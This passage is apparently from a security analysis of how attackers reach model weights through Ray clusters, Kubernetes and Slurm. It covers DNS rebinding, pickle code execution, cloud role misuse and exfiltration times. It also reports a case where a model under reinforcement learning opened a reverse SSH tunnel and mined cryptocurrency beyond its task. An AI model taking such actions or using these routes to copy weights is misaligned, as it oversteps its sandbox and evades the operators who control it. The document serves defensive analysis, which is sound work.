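3. The script sends another request to the same name. The browser looks the name up again and connects to the developer's own machine. The name has not changed, so the browser still treats this as the same site.
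4. Ray receives a job submission and runs the command in it.

Ray's developers had anticipated requests from web pages and added a check to block them. Every browser sends a User-Agent header, which identifies the software making the request and starts with "Mozilla" in all common browsers. Ray refused job submissions with such a header. OSV, Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, reproduces the code in its advisory on the flaw, *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025). A comment in the code describes the check as very weak but hard for a browser to bypass, because a script on a page supposedly could not alter the header.

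In fact, the standard for such requests, called Fetch, lets a script set the header to any value. Firefox and Safari follow the standard, but a bug in Chrome stops scripts from changing the header, which happened to protect Chrome users. A researcher at Oligo thought of changing the header, and another, then at the security company Socket, added the DNS rebinding and built a working demonstration.

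The demonstration starts Ray without setting an address for the dashboard, so the dashboard listens on localhost. This is the safest setting, but it does not stop the attack. In Anyscale's guidance on the flaw, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026) muddles this point by correctly explaining how a web page reaches `localhost:8265`, but then warning that a dashboard listening on all interfaces is in the exact position from which attackers exploited the flaw. Binding to localhost is still good advice because it keeps out the rest of the office network.

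The attack also works against Ray clusters elsewhere on a company's network. The attacker points the site's domain name to the cluster's internal address, and the developer's browser makes the connection. A firewall that blocks outside connections doesn't stop the attack, because the browser connects from inside the network. Saglam writes that every host and service within the boundary is in effect authorized to submit work to the cluster. On an office network, that could include every laptop and any web page open on it.

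Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, replaced the header check with a better test of whether a request comes from a web page. It also added an optional token login, which protects better because a malicious page can neither read nor guess the token. Browser makers withdrew an earlier attempt to restrict how web pages connect to local networks, but they have recently begun to do so, 19 years after they learned of DNS rebinding.

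### Has anyone exploited the browser flaw?

MITRE's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025) records that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed the flaw two days after publication and found only proof-of-concept code. On 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had until 20 August to patch Ray or stop running it. CISA sets deadlines as short as three days only for flaws it considers especially risky. Saglam accepts the listing as accurate but gives no details of the attacks or the victims.

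The one attempt that researchers have described in detail probably failed. In *RondoDox Botnet*, a study for the security company Bitsight, Godinho followed a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) that tried 174 different exploits on Bitsight's honeypots. Its operators added this exploit on 24 November 2025, two days before the CVE came out, because a demonstration was already public. But they sent their requests with a User-Agent header that began with "Mozilla", and Ray's old check rejects such requests.

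The operators seem not to have understood what they had copied. Their servers sent requests directly to machines on the internet, not through a developer's browser, so they didn't need DNS rebinding or a disguised header. If a Ray dashboard was open to the internet, they could have simply submitted a job, as the ShadowRay attackers did. A honeypot count of "exploitation attempts" would still include their requests. Godinho's observations end in February 2026, so they don't explain why CISA changed its assessment in August, by which time attackers may have been using the technique correctly.

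### A second gap in the same filter

The fix in 2.52.0 was incomplete. Ray's filter for requests from browsers covered only POST and PUT, which send data to a server, and missed DELETE, which asks the server to remove something. NVD's *CVE-2026-27482 Detail* (2026) reports that a web page using DNS rebinding could still send DELETE requests to a dashboard it could reach, as could anyone on the same network.

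This flaw is much less serious. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-21334* (2026) lists the requests involved, which delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve, the part of Ray that answers users' queries with a trained model. None of them runs code or reveals data, so an attacker could interrupt a company's service for a while but could not copy a model this way. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2.54.0, and the public notices of February 2026 told users to upgrade to it. Operators who had recently upgraded to 2.52.0 needed to upgrade again.

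Requests that only read data were also a problem. Developers often pass cloud keys and database passwords to a job as environment variables, which the dashboard used to display. According to Ray's dashboard guide, a malicious page could have read them through DNS rebinding if the dashboard was exposed without a login. Ray now hides the values from browsers, but its command-line tools still show them in full. The maintainers have had to deal separately with pages that submit jobs, pages that delete things and pages that read secrets. A mandatory login would have covered all three, as well as any other case that nobody has noticed yet.

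### Was it a vulnerability?

According to Oligo, the organization behind the CVE catalog labels an entry "disputed" when someone contests it, and takes no position on who is right. The label therefore doesn't settle whether Ray's lack of a login was a vulnerability. But many of the scanners that companies use to check their software for known flaws skip disputed entries. Oligo has an interest in pointing out these scanners' failings, because its own product competes with them, but it correctly reported in March 2024 that Google's database did not contain the Ray entry.

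The flaw now appears in Google's database, as OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), and in the one GitLab uses to scan software, as GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023). Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote in 2025 that companies can now detect it. They may be too optimistic, because the Google entry lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, the two that Bishop Fox named in its advisory. The Jobs API had no login in later versions either, so a scanner that relied on this entry alone would not flag a cluster running one of them.

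A complete list of versions would not solve the problem, because the same copy of Ray is safe on one network and exposed on another. Since 2.52.0, it also matters whether the operator has turned on the login. A scanner that reads version numbers can't detect either condition. Anyscale has a point that a cluster's risk depends largely on how it was deployed. Lumelsky and Elbaz come close to agreeing, since they accept that the design is safe on a trusted network and call the result a "configuration vulnerability at scale".

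But Anyscale's stronger claim, that the missing login was not even a bug, is hard to reconcile with how it handled the browser flaw. In 2023 it argued that anyone who can send the dashboard a request can run code by design, so no bug in the dashboard gives them anything extra. By that logic, a malicious web page that can send the dashboard a request through a browser would also gain nothing extra. Yet Anyscale accepted CVE-2025-62593 as a vulnerability, fixed it and told users to upgrade. The header check that failed was itself a weak attempt to tell wanted requests from unwanted ones.

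So the maintainers already accepted, at least for browsers, that being able to reach Ray is different from having permission to use it. Bishop Fox had asked them to apply that distinction to everyone. It filed the flaw under "Missing Authentication for Critical Function", a standard category of software weakness that fits the case. The flaw can be called a vulnerability even if Anyscale was right about networks. Even with a login, it would have been unwise to put Ray on the internet, and a login would not have restrained authorized users. But if operators had switched it on, it would have stopped the anonymous job submissions that began both ShadowRay campaigns.

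The default matters because of that last condition. The official entry, last updated in October 2026, is still marked as disputed and has an added note that customers can choose to use a token. In August 2026 Saglam recommended turning the login on for development as well as production. He wrote that Anyscale was working to make it the default, but gave no date.

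## What can someone who controls a Ray job, or Ray itself, do to model weights?

Someone who can run a job on a Ray cluster can usually copy any weights that the cluster's own programs can read, and may be able to alter them too. Part of this power comes from Ray, which does not keep one job apart from another. The rest comes from the cloud account and the operating system user that Ray runs under. It also matters where the attacker starts:

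- an outsider can connect to one of Ray's ports but has no permission to use the cluster;
- a submitter can run jobs;
- a head node attacker controls the machine that runs Ray's control plane.

### How attackers move between these positions

On a cluster without a login, an outsider can submit jobs immediately. If the operator has turned on token login, the outsider needs the token, a flaw in Ray, or an unwitting insider, such as a developer who opens a malicious web page. An outsider who can watch network traffic may be able to read the token, because Ray sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption.

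An attacker can also become a submitter without attacking the port, most simply by stealing an engineer's laptop. Ray stores the token in plain text in the user's home directory by default, and the token never expires. The cluster keeps the same token for as long as it runs, so the operator can't cancel one engineer's access without restarting the cluster and giving everyone a new token. The thief still has to get onto a network that can reach the cluster. If the laptop's owner launched the cluster, the laptop may also hold the Amazon keys used to launch it, since Ray's guide to Amazon's cloud gives a plain text file as one place to keep them. The thief may then be able to open a remote shell on the head node with one command, `ray attach`.

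An attacker can get the same access as a job, without stealing anything, by putting malicious code in a package the job uses. A job's runtime environment can list packages to install, and Python runs a package's code when the job imports it. The engineer who submitted the job did nothing wrong, and the job history looks normal.

An AI agent is a submitter if an engineer lets it launch experiments. Code written by a model can also have a job's access without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, for example, the training system runs the model's code to test it, and only a sandbox limits what that code can reach.

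Any of these attackers can use one job to gain lasting access. Every machine in the cluster needs the token, so a job running under the same user can normally read it and send it elsewhere.

Someone who submits a Ray job can often run code on the head node, because a job's entrypoint runs there by default, according to Ray's *FAQ*. The entrypoint runs elsewhere only if the submitter requests processors, accelerators, memory or other resources for it, so an attacker can choose whether it runs on the head node. An ordinary Ray cluster therefore does little to separate a job submitter from an attacker on the head node, and an operator who wants that separation has to enforce it outside Ray.

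### Why Ray does not separate jobs

Ray's maintainers allow several users to share a cluster but advise against it in production, partly because jobs "have full access to a Ray cluster and all of the resources within it".

One reason for this is speed. Ray is built to run a single program on many machines, and the parts of that program have to exchange a lot of data. Because the workers on a machine share the object store, they don't have to copy that data. In one example in Ray's *Serialization*, a task that adds up a 1 GiB PyTorch tensor (an array of numbers) takes 23.5 seconds when Ray copies the tensor and 7.9 seconds when the task reads it from shared memory.

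The faster mode is off by default for PyTorch tensors because PyTorch can't mark a tensor as read-only. If one process changes a shared tensor, the change may appear in other processes on the same machine. If the tensor holds model weights, a malicious task with access to it could alter the model while another task is using it, without accessing any file.

The parts of one Ray job share memory for speed, but that doesn't explain why other jobs can use the same memory. Ray could check which job owns an object or an actor, but the workers on a machine normally run under one operating system user, so a malicious job could bypass this check by reading files or memory through the operating system. Effective isolation would need separate users, containers or machines, which Ray leaves to the operator. The maintainers have a good argument for this, as long as operators know that isolation is their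 responsibility.

Users can also share a Ray cluster by accident. *Can a ray-cluster be user local?*, a question on Ray's forum, describes a server with several accounts. Once user A starts Ray, user B can see the cluster, and B's new jobs start on it. B's tasks then run in worker processes that belong to A, so they can read A's files. Someone replied that Ray probably had no built-in way to restrict a cluster to one user. The token login can now keep B out if A turns it on.

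### How receiving data can mean running code

Ray sends objects between machines with pickle, extended by a library called cloudpickle. The extension lets Ray send functions and classes defined in the job itself, which it must do to run that code on other machines.

The risk comes from the way pickle handles objects that can't be copied as bytes, such as an open connection to a database. A programmer can give such an object a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its arguments. Pickle records both, and the receiver calls the function to rebuild the object. In Ray's example, the function opens a new connection to the database at `/tmp/db`. An attacker could instead make the method return Python's function for running shell commands, with a command that downloads a program as its argument. The receiver would run the command while loading the object, before it could inspect the object.

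A worker loads the arguments of a task, and the program that requested the task loads the result. A compromised worker can return a malicious result that runs code when the driver loads it, and the driver may have access that the worker lacks. If an engineer is using Ray Client, the result may be loaded on the engineer's laptop.

Twice in 2026, the maintainers also had to fix Ray code that loaded pickles from data files. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41486* (2026) describes a flaw in how Ray's data library read Parquet, a common format for tables. Ray passed part of a Parquet file's description of its columns to cloudpickle, so malicious code in the file would run before Ray read any rows. The maintainers had fixed a related flaw in May 2024, reintroduced the problem in July 2025, and fixed it again in version 2.55.0.

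That fix did not cover WebDataset archives, which bundle training examples into one file. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-57516* (2026), Ray automatically loaded any pickle files in such an archive, and loaded any PyTorch files with the setting that blocks code execution turned off. An attacker could share a malicious archive on a model-sharing site or by email. The maintainers fixed this in version 2.56.0. Neither entry reports an actual attack.

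These flaws gave anyone who supplied training data the same power as someone who could submit jobs. The supplier didn't need to reach a port or know the token, because an authorized user's job opened the file. Upgrading fixes both flaws, but the machines in a cluster still send each other pickled Python objects, and an attacker who controls one machine can use that traffic to attack the others.

### Routes from a job to the weights

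Someone who can submit a Ray job can look for model weights in storage, on a machine's disk or in another program's memory. They can also choose which machine to search, or change what the next training run will load.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Where the power comes from | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read checkpoint storage | A workload identity that can read the files | The cloud account | An identity that can read only its own run's files |
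| Read files and shared memory on a machine | A process on the machine, with permission to read them | The operating system for files, Ray for stored objects | Separate machines, or containers that share no files or memory |
| Get inside another process | The same user or root, or the name of a Ray actor | The operating system, or Ray for actors | Separate users for the operating system route, a separate cluster for the Ray route |
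| Run a task on a chosen machine | Permission to submit any job | Ray | A separate cluster |
| Change the code, image or checkpoint of the next run | Permission to write where that run reads | The cloud account or the filesystem | Read-only storage, or a signature check before loading |

An outsider cannot use any of these routes until Ray accepts a job from them, after which they have the same routes as any other job submitter. An attacker who controls the head node can also use these routes by starting a process on any worker node.

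#### Checkpoint storage

A program on a rented Amazon machine can reach checkpoint storage without a password. It requests temporary keys from an address on the machine, and Amazon returns keys that carry the permissions of the machine's role. Any process that can reach that address, including a malicious job, can get the same keys.

By default, Ray's tool for launching clusters on Amazon gives the nodes full permissions for EC2, the service that rents out machines, and S3, the service that stores files. The maintainers call this a good default for trying Ray out and explain how to change it. Until the operator changes it, a job can read any S3 bucket in the account that no other rule protects, including buckets unrelated to Ray.

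An older Anyscale page, *Access Resources From Cloud*, describes clusters where only the head node gets the role unless the user also configures the workers. A job can still use the role on these clusters, because its entrypoint runs on the head node by default.

Ray's optional monitoring set-up on Amazon adds more permissions. One, `ssm:SendCommand`, lets its holder run commands on other machines through Amazon's management service. Depending on how the operator restricts it, a job could use it to reach machines outside the Ray cluster. Another, `iam:PassRole`, lets its holder assign a role to a new machine. Together with full EC2 permissions, this could let a job start a machine with a more powerful role than its own. Ray does not grant any of this access, and fixing Ray's own flaws would not reduce it.

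#### Files, shared memory and other processes

On a worker node, the job can search for downloaded models, temporary checkpoints and objects that Ray has moved from memory to disk. These are ordinary files, so the operating system's file permissions control who can read them. If Ray runs as root, as it did on many of the clusters Oligo examined, the job can read all of them.

An intruder who is already on a machine doesn't need the token to connect to its object store, though fetching a particular object still requires its identifier. Anyscale exempts some local connections from the token check, including those to the object store, because it treats everything on one node as trusted.

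Weights may also be in the private memory of another process. Linux lets a process read the environment variables of other processes that belong to the same user. This is one way Lumelsky and Elbaz found cloud credentials and security tokens on the machines in ShadowRay 2.0. Linux's debugging interface also lets one process read another's memory or make it run different code. Many systems restrict this to a process's own children, but root can ignore the restriction. An attacker who gets code into the training process can copy its weights from the accelerator, as the training program does when it saves a checkpoint.

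A Ray job can also reach another job's actors by name, regardless of which operating system user it runs as. Putting the actors in a separate namespace doesn't prevent this. Ray's *Named Actors* gives an example in which one job creates an actor called "orange" in the namespace "colors". A second job, in the namespace "fruit", gets an error when it asks for "orange", but succeeds when it adds `namespace="colors"` to the request.

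Once a job has found the actor, it can call the actor's methods, some of which may return weights. Even if none do, the job can send a malicious pickle as an argument. When the actor's process loads the pickle, it runs the attacker's code in the same process as the weights. The attacker has to know the actor's name and namespace, but needs no permission beyond the right to run a job.

#### Choosing the machine

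Both kinds of search work best on a machine that has the weights. Ray lets users choose which machine runs a task with a setting called `NodeAffinitySchedulingStrategy`, which the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers used to spread their miner. According to Ray's *Scheduling*, the user gives the machine's identifier, and the task runs there, waits for free capacity or fails.

A training run may have reserved the whole machine for weeks, which could keep an attacker's task waiting. But the attacker can declare that the task needs no processors, so it should fit even on a fully reserved machine. Once running, the task can use as much of the machine as the operating system allows, whatever the attacker declared.

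If the weights are in the object store and the attacker has a reference to them, the attacker may not need to specify which machine holds them. Ray normally tries to run a task on the machine that already holds the most data for that task's arguments.

If the model is sharded, the attacker can send one task to every machine and collect the shards. No public report describes anyone stealing a model this way, but it would take little more code than the loop that the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers wrote for their miner.

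#### The next run

An attacker who can change the files a future job will use can also compromise that job. Training code often sits in a shared folder, and the programs it needs are in a container image. If the attacker changes either, the next run will execute the new version with that run's permissions, which may be greater than the attacker's. A modified checkpoint can also run the attacker's code if the program that loads it accepts arbitrary pickles.

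Ray's guide to Amazon's cloud lists commands that attach a shared filesystem to the cluster's machines, and the last one is `sudo chmod 777 efs`. This lets every user on those machines add, delete and replace files in the filesystem's top folder. It avoids permission errors, but it also lets every job replace any training scripts a team keeps there. The default S3 permissions similarly let jobs replace checkpoints, since they include writing as well as reading.

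An attack by this route can persist after the cluster is shut down, because shutting down every machine removes a reverse shell but leaves an altered script in storage. The route also allows harm other than theft. Someone who can replace a checkpoint can substitute a model that behaves differently, and the owner might not notice if nobody compares the file with a trusted record of the original.

### What does control of the head node add?

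For someone who only wants to copy weights, controlling the head node adds fairly little to what they could already do by submitting jobs. It is more useful for changing what other people's jobs do and for hiding the intrusion.

An attacker who controls the head node could replace the code of a remote function stored in the Global Control Service. A worker fetching that function for the first time would then run the attacker's version inside a legitimate job, and no extra job would appear in the history. The attacker could also read the code and settings that users submit, including any passwords in the settings, and delete records of earlier activity.

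The attacker can also use the autoscaler's permission to create machines in the cloud account, either to rent accelerators at the owner's expense or to start machines that Ray doesn't manage. As with storage, the limits depend on the role the operator chose.

An attacker who controls Ray does not automatically control everything beneath it. If Ray runs as an ordinary user, an attacker on the head node does not become root on the workers. The attacker also does not get a decryption key that only a separate service holds, unless that service releases the key to the cluster's jobs. Someone who can run code inside a legitimate job can usually get any key that the job can get.

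### How long does it take to copy a model?

The attacker still has to move the weights out, and large models take time to copy. One trillion parameters at one byte each occupy 1 TB, or eight trillion bits. At 10 Gbit/s (ten billion bits per second), copying them takes 800 seconds. The table gives the time at three speeds for this model and the 140 GB model. Its last column shows how much data each connection could carry in 22 hours, which is how long Lumelsky and Elbaz saw one reverse shell stay open.

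| Connection speed | 1 TB model | 140 GB model | Data sent in 22 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 2 minutes | 99 TB |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes | 9.9 TB |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 31 hours | 99 GB |

At 1 Gbit/s, an attacker could copy the trillion-parameter model almost ten times in 22 hours. At about 100 Mbit/s, a speed many homes have, they could copy it once. Lumelsky and Elbaz do not give the speed of the connection they observed, so these figures show only that the session was long enough to copy the model at these speeds.

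These times assume that the connection is the bottleneck and that the attacker has all of it. Slow storage or competing traffic would lengthen them. An attacker could shorten them by sending from several machines at once, or by rounding each weight to half a byte, which halves the time but usually makes the model somewhat worse. Sixteen machines sending at 1 Gbit/s each would need a little over eight minutes for 1 TB, unless they shared an internet connection slower than 16 Gbit/s.

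A limit of 10 Mbit/s on all outgoing traffic would give the owner nine days to notice the theft, but only if it applies to the route the attacker uses. Someone who downloads checkpoints from the cloud provider with a stolen key doesn't use the cluster's connection. Training clusters often move terabytes of data and checkpoints, so the amount of traffic may not reveal the theft, and an unfamiliar destination is a better warning sign.

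### A model that opened its own way out

In one reported case, the unauthorized code on a training system came from the model being trained. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team working on Alibaba's cloud built ROME, an open-source model that completes programming tasks by running commands. The team trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in sandboxes and the training program rewards success. The team's training framework, ROLL, uses Ray to allocate resources and schedule work, according to its project page. A separate system, ROCK, runs the sandboxes and restricts each one's network access.

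Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an intruder. When the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, it compared the alert times with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the model starting the commands responsible.

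In the most striking case, the model opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Like a reverse shell, the tunnel starts from the inside and lets someone outside connect back, so it gets past a firewall that blocks only incoming connections. The model also used accelerators meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The task prompts hadn't asked for either action, and the tasks didn't require them. The team attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning, as a side effect of letting the model use tools freely.

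The alerts matched the model's own commands, which is good evidence that an intruder was not responsible. An intruder is the obvious alternative explanation because human attackers also set up mining and reverse connections on Ray clusters. The team describes the logs without reproducing them, and does not say who, if anyone, was at the other end of the tunnel. It also does not explain how the traffic got out of the sandbox, so there is no basis for blaming Ray.

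The team does not report that the model copied any weights. But a tunnel to an outside machine can also carry a checkpoint, if the process that opened the tunnel can read one. Running the model's code was part of the training, so the model did not have to steal a token or exploit the Jobs API.

The team responded by training ROME on examples of safe behavior in tasks with hidden security traps. This may make such actions rarer, but it does not change what the model's code can access. The first warning came from the firewall, and the training metrics had not shown the problem.

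## Do Kubernetes, Slurm and other orchestrators hold the same powers?

Kubernetes and Slurm can start programs on every machine they manage, as Ray can, so an attacker who controls any of the three can usually copy the weights on those machines. The larger difference is in what an ordinary user can do. On a well-configured Kubernetes or Slurm cluster, permission to run one job gives access to much less than it does on Ray. Four questions bring this out:

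- Who may submit work?
- Which account does the work run under?
- What can the orchestrator's daemon (the background program on each machine) do there?
- What does an attacker gain by taking over the control plane?

### How Kubernetes decides who may run what

Every request to Kubernetes goes to the API server, which is the center of its control plane. The API server identifies the sender, confirms that the sender has permission, and checks the request's content against the cluster's policies. If a request for a new pod passes, the scheduler picks a machine, and the kubelet, Kubernetes' daemon on that machine, starts the pod.

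Kubernetes permissions normally come from role-based access control (RBAC). Each rule pairs a type of object, such as pods, with verbs such as `get` or `create`. *Using RBAC Authorization*, in the Kubernetes documentation, describes a Role as a set of rules that applies within one namespace, and a ClusterRole as a set that can apply to the whole cluster. An administrator binds the role to a person or service account. Rules can only add permissions, so no rule can take away what another has granted.

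A Kubernetes namespace is a security boundary, unlike a Ray namespace. Two teams can share a Kubernetes cluster without having permissions over each other's pods.

Every pod runs under one of the service accounts in its namespace. By default, Kubernetes puts that account's token inside the pod, where any code can use it to send requests to the API server. The large cloud providers also let administrators link a service account to a cloud role, so the choice of account can determine which checkpoints a pod can read.

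### What comes with permission to create a pod

Suppose an engineer is allowed to create pods in a namespace called `training` but not to read its Secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys. One Secret contains the key to the team's checkpoint storage. The engineer submits a pod that mounts this Secret as a file and prints it to the log. The API server accepts the pod because the engineer is allowed to create pods, without checking whether the engineer is allowed to read the Secret it mounts.

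In *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, the Kubernetes maintainers warn that someone who can create pods in a namespace can also mount its storage volumes and run pods under any of its service accounts. They therefore advise administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak. Those volumes may contain checkpoints, so if a team keeps its experiments and its best model in the same namespace, anyone who can run an experiment can probably read the model.

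Someone who can run a privileged pod can take over the machine it runs on. A pod can also mount part of the machine's filesystem through a `hostPath` volume, which can let it read other containers' data or use the kubelet's credentials. Kubernetes includes policies that block such pods, but an administrator has to enforce them.

Many Kubernetes projects keep privileges they don't need. Linux divides root's power into units called capabilities, and containers start with a default set of them. *KubeCap* (2026) found that only 7 of 52 public Kubernetes projects with containers dropped all capabilities and then added back the ones they needed. In a second collection, 2 of 15 did. These are published configurations, and companies may tighten them before use.

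Several other permissions are more powerful than their names suggest. The guidance from Kubernetes includes these:

| Permission | What the holder can do with it |
|---|---|
| `list` on Secrets | Read the contents of the Secrets, not only their names |
| `get` on `nodes/proxy` | Run commands in every pod on a machine |
| `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | Obtain a token for an existing service account |
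| `bind` on roles | Hand out permissions that the holder doesn't have |
| `impersonate` on users | Act with another user's permissions |
| `patch` on a namespace | Change the labels that set its security policy |

The `nodes/proxy` permission matters most for weights in memory. Someone with this permission can run a command inside a training pod, next to the decrypted weights, because the kubelet accepts commands over a type of connection that begins as a `get` request. The request bypasses the cluster's audit log and its checks on new pods. Administrators may grant the permission to monitoring tools because it uses the verb `get` and so looks read-only. The Kubernetes maintainers strengthened their warning about it in January 2026.

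### What an attacker gets from one machine

The kubelet has to start and stop containers, so it normally runs as root and can read everything on its own machine. Its power over the rest of the cluster is smaller. *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation*, a talk at the 2022 Black Hat security conference, points out that Kubernetes gives the kubelet restricted credentials, not administrator ones.

An attacker who breaks out of a container can also use the tokens of the other pods on that machine. Most of these tokens belong to ordinary applications and are of little use elsewhere, but some belong to add-ons for monitoring, networking or storage, which often run a pod on every machine in the cluster. The talk calls pods with powerful tokens "trampoline pods", because an attacker can use them to jump to other machines or to higher privileges.

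Yang, Shen and colleagues, in *Take Over the Whole Cluster*, a conference paper from 2023, studied how often this works. They assume that the attacker already controls one worker machine, and ask whether the permissions of installed add-ons are enough to take over the rest. Their main example is Kubevirt, which runs virtual machines on Kubernetes. One of its components, `virt-handler`, runs on every machine and could modify any machine's record in the cluster. Another, `virt-operator`, runs on a machine that the scheduler picks and could read every Secret. The attack combines the two:

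1. The attacker takes the `virt-handler` token from the captured machine and uses it to mark all the other machines as unavailable.
2. Kubernetes moves `virt-operator` to the only machine left, which is the attacker's.
3. The attacker takes the `virt-operator` token and reads all the Secrets in the cluster. If one of them contains an administrator's token, the attacker now controls the cluster.

An attacker sometimes needs only one add-on. CubeFS, a storage system, ran a pod on every machine under an account that could read all Secrets. In other cases the attacker has to combine add-ons from different vendors.

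Yang and colleagues found potential risks of this kind in 51 of the 153 projects hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes. They also found risky add-ons in four cloud companies' Kubernetes services: 3 of 14 at Google, 3 of 13 at Amazon, 2 of 7 at Microsoft and 9 of 13 at Alibaba. All four companies confirmed the findings. Google paid a reward of $1,337, and Microsoft promised only to consider a fix as an additional layer of defense. By the time the paper came out, 32 of the 51 projects had replied and 10 had fixed the problem.

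Some of the 51 projects are dangerous only alongside another add-on, and the last step needs an administrator's token that may not exist, so one in three is not the share of Kubernetes clusters that an attacker could take over. But someone who wants to steal a model could stop before the last step, since a Secret with a storage key may be enough.

*KubeKeeper*, a later and larger study by Rostamipoor, Sadeghi and Polychronakis, scanned the configuration files of 498 applications and found that 202 (41%) had permissions that could expose Secrets. Most of the 202 had permission to read Secrets directly, and most also had an indirect route, such as permission to create pods that mount them. The sample includes some applications from earlier studies and the test was different, so the rise from 33% to 41% does not show a trend.

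Rostamipoor and colleagues also describe a case in which the attacker doesn't need to capture a machine first. The add-on ingress-nginx, which over 40% of Kubernetes clusters use to direct incoming web traffic, had a flaw that let anyone with network access run code in it under certain conditions. By default, the add-on's account could read every Secret in the cluster, so an attacker could use it to read Secrets that Kubernetes would otherwise have denied them.

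### Operators

In Kubernetes, an operator is a program that manages one kind of application on users' behalf. With KubeRay, for example, a user creates an object that describes the desired Ray cluster, and the operator creates the head and worker pods and replaces any that fail.

The operator needs its permissions constantly, because a user may create or change an object at any time. It often needs them in every namespace. An attacker who gets into the operator's pod also gets its token. Red Hat's *Why your RBAC linter misses privilege escalation chains* (2026) gives an example that takes three commands: one to check the token's permissions, one to make the account an administrator, and one to read every Secret. Kubernetes blocks the second command unless the account has the `bind` permission or already has all the rights it is granting.

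An attacker may not need access to the operator's pod. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Bulkhead*, studied attackers whose only permission is to create objects in one namespace. Some operators let a user's object refer to a Secret in another team's namespace. Kubernetes lets the attacker create such an object because the object itself is in the attacker's namespace. The operator then fetches the other team's Secret with its own broader permissions and uses or leaks it.

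Chen and colleagues examined 2,268 operators and found that more than 300 (over 14%) were potentially vulnerable. Developers had confirmed seven cases by the time the paper was submitted. The gap is partly due to the time it takes to confirm a flaw, but some of the unconfirmed cases could be false alarms from the scanning tools. The attack is still worrying because it misuses permissions that the operator needs, so removing unnecessary permissions won't stop it.

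### What the KubeRay operator may do

Oligo Security found a KubeRay operator with administrator rights during the first ShadowRay campaign. The published evidence, a screenshot with a one-line caption, doesn't show how the operator got those rights. Someone may have granted them to get past an error message.

According to Ray's *Helm Chart RBAC*, KubeRay's installation creates a ClusterRole for the operator by default, and the operator watches every namespace. Administrators can confine the operator to the namespace where they install it by setting `singleNamespaceInstall` to true, or give it a list of namespaces to watch.

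*Enable or Disable the kuberay operator pod*, a support page from Lucidworks, which includes KubeRay in its search software, gives an example of the operator's ClusterRole. The role lets the operator create, read, change and delete pods, network services, batch jobs and ingresses throughout the cluster, as well as Ray's own objects. It has no rule for Secrets, but the current operator must have some rights over them, because KubeRay generates a cluster's login token and stores it in a Secret, according to Anyscale's *Introducing KubeRay v1.6 and v1.7* (2026).

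These permissions are formally narrower than an administrator's, but they allow creating pods in every namespace, which is enough for most purposes. Someone with the operator's token could start a pod in any namespace and mount the Secrets and checkpoint volumes there. Unless a policy forbids privileged pods, they could also take over the machine running the pod. An attacker who wants weights would gain little more from full administrator rights.

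The Lucidworks page also shows how an operator ends up with more permissions than the administrator intended. Lucidworks tells customers to set `singleNamespaceInstall` to true. If the operator then fails because it can't list pods across the cluster, Lucidworks tells them to give it the ClusterRole, which undoes the restriction.

Other machine learning tools also have broad permissions, as KubeRay does. *Kubernetes RBAC*, a page from the orchestration company Union, lists a component that can perform every action on Secrets, roles and cluster-wide role bindings. *Reduce permissions in rhods-operator CSV*, an older request in Red Hat's issue tracker, records that the operator for the company's data science platform had administrator permissions over the entire cluster. A GitHub user similarly asked the developers of an operator for Spark, a data-processing system, to narrow its ClusterRole.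 These tools all create workloads for many teams, and one broad role is the easiest way to let them do it.

### Slurm

Slurm comes from supercomputing, where many people share one large machine, and its security depends mainly on ordinary Unix user accounts. A researcher logs in to the cluster and submits a script, and Slurm's controller, `slurmctld`, decides when and where to run it. On each chosen machine, a daemon called `slurmd` starts a helper, `slurmstepd`, which runs the script under the researcher's own account.

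If Alice's checkpoint files are readable only by Alice, Bob's job can't open them, even on the same machine. Ray jobs have no such protection from one another. The protection depends on file permissions, though, and research teams often make checkpoints readable to a whole group, which lets any member's job copy them. Letting users start privileged Docker containers, as in Wu and Su's script, weakens the protection much further, because a user with root in such a container can usually get root on the machine.

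Only root can start programs under other people's accounts, so `slurmd` has to run as root. A flaw in Slurm's code on the worker machines can therefore be serious. In September 2026, Wickberg's *Slurm versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8, and 25.05.9 are now available* announced fixes for a series of flaws. One let an oversized variable in a job's settings overflow a region of memory in `slurmstepd`. Whoever submits the job controls those settings, and Debian's *CVE-2026-65108* notes that `slurmstepd` is running as root when the overflow happens. Attackers can sometimes use such an overflow to run their own code, which here would give an ordinary user root access. Neither notice reports that anyone has done so.

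Slurm also keeps administrative ranks in an accounting database. A coordinator manages the users of one project, while an administrator can change almost anything the controller manages. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-43904* (2026) describes a flaw that let a coordinator promote a user to administrator. The September releases fixed a similar flaw that let operators, who rank just below administrators, alter administrators' accounts.

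#### The shared key

`slurmd` must verify who sent each order it receives, and most Slurm sites use a separate program called MUNGE for this. Samuel (2026), in *Munge (used by Slurm and others) CVE*, describes it as signing messages to show which user created them, and when and where. Every machine in the cluster has the same secret key, which ordinary users can't read. MUNGE on the sender's machine signs the message with the key, and MUNGE on the receiving machine checks the signature with its own copy.

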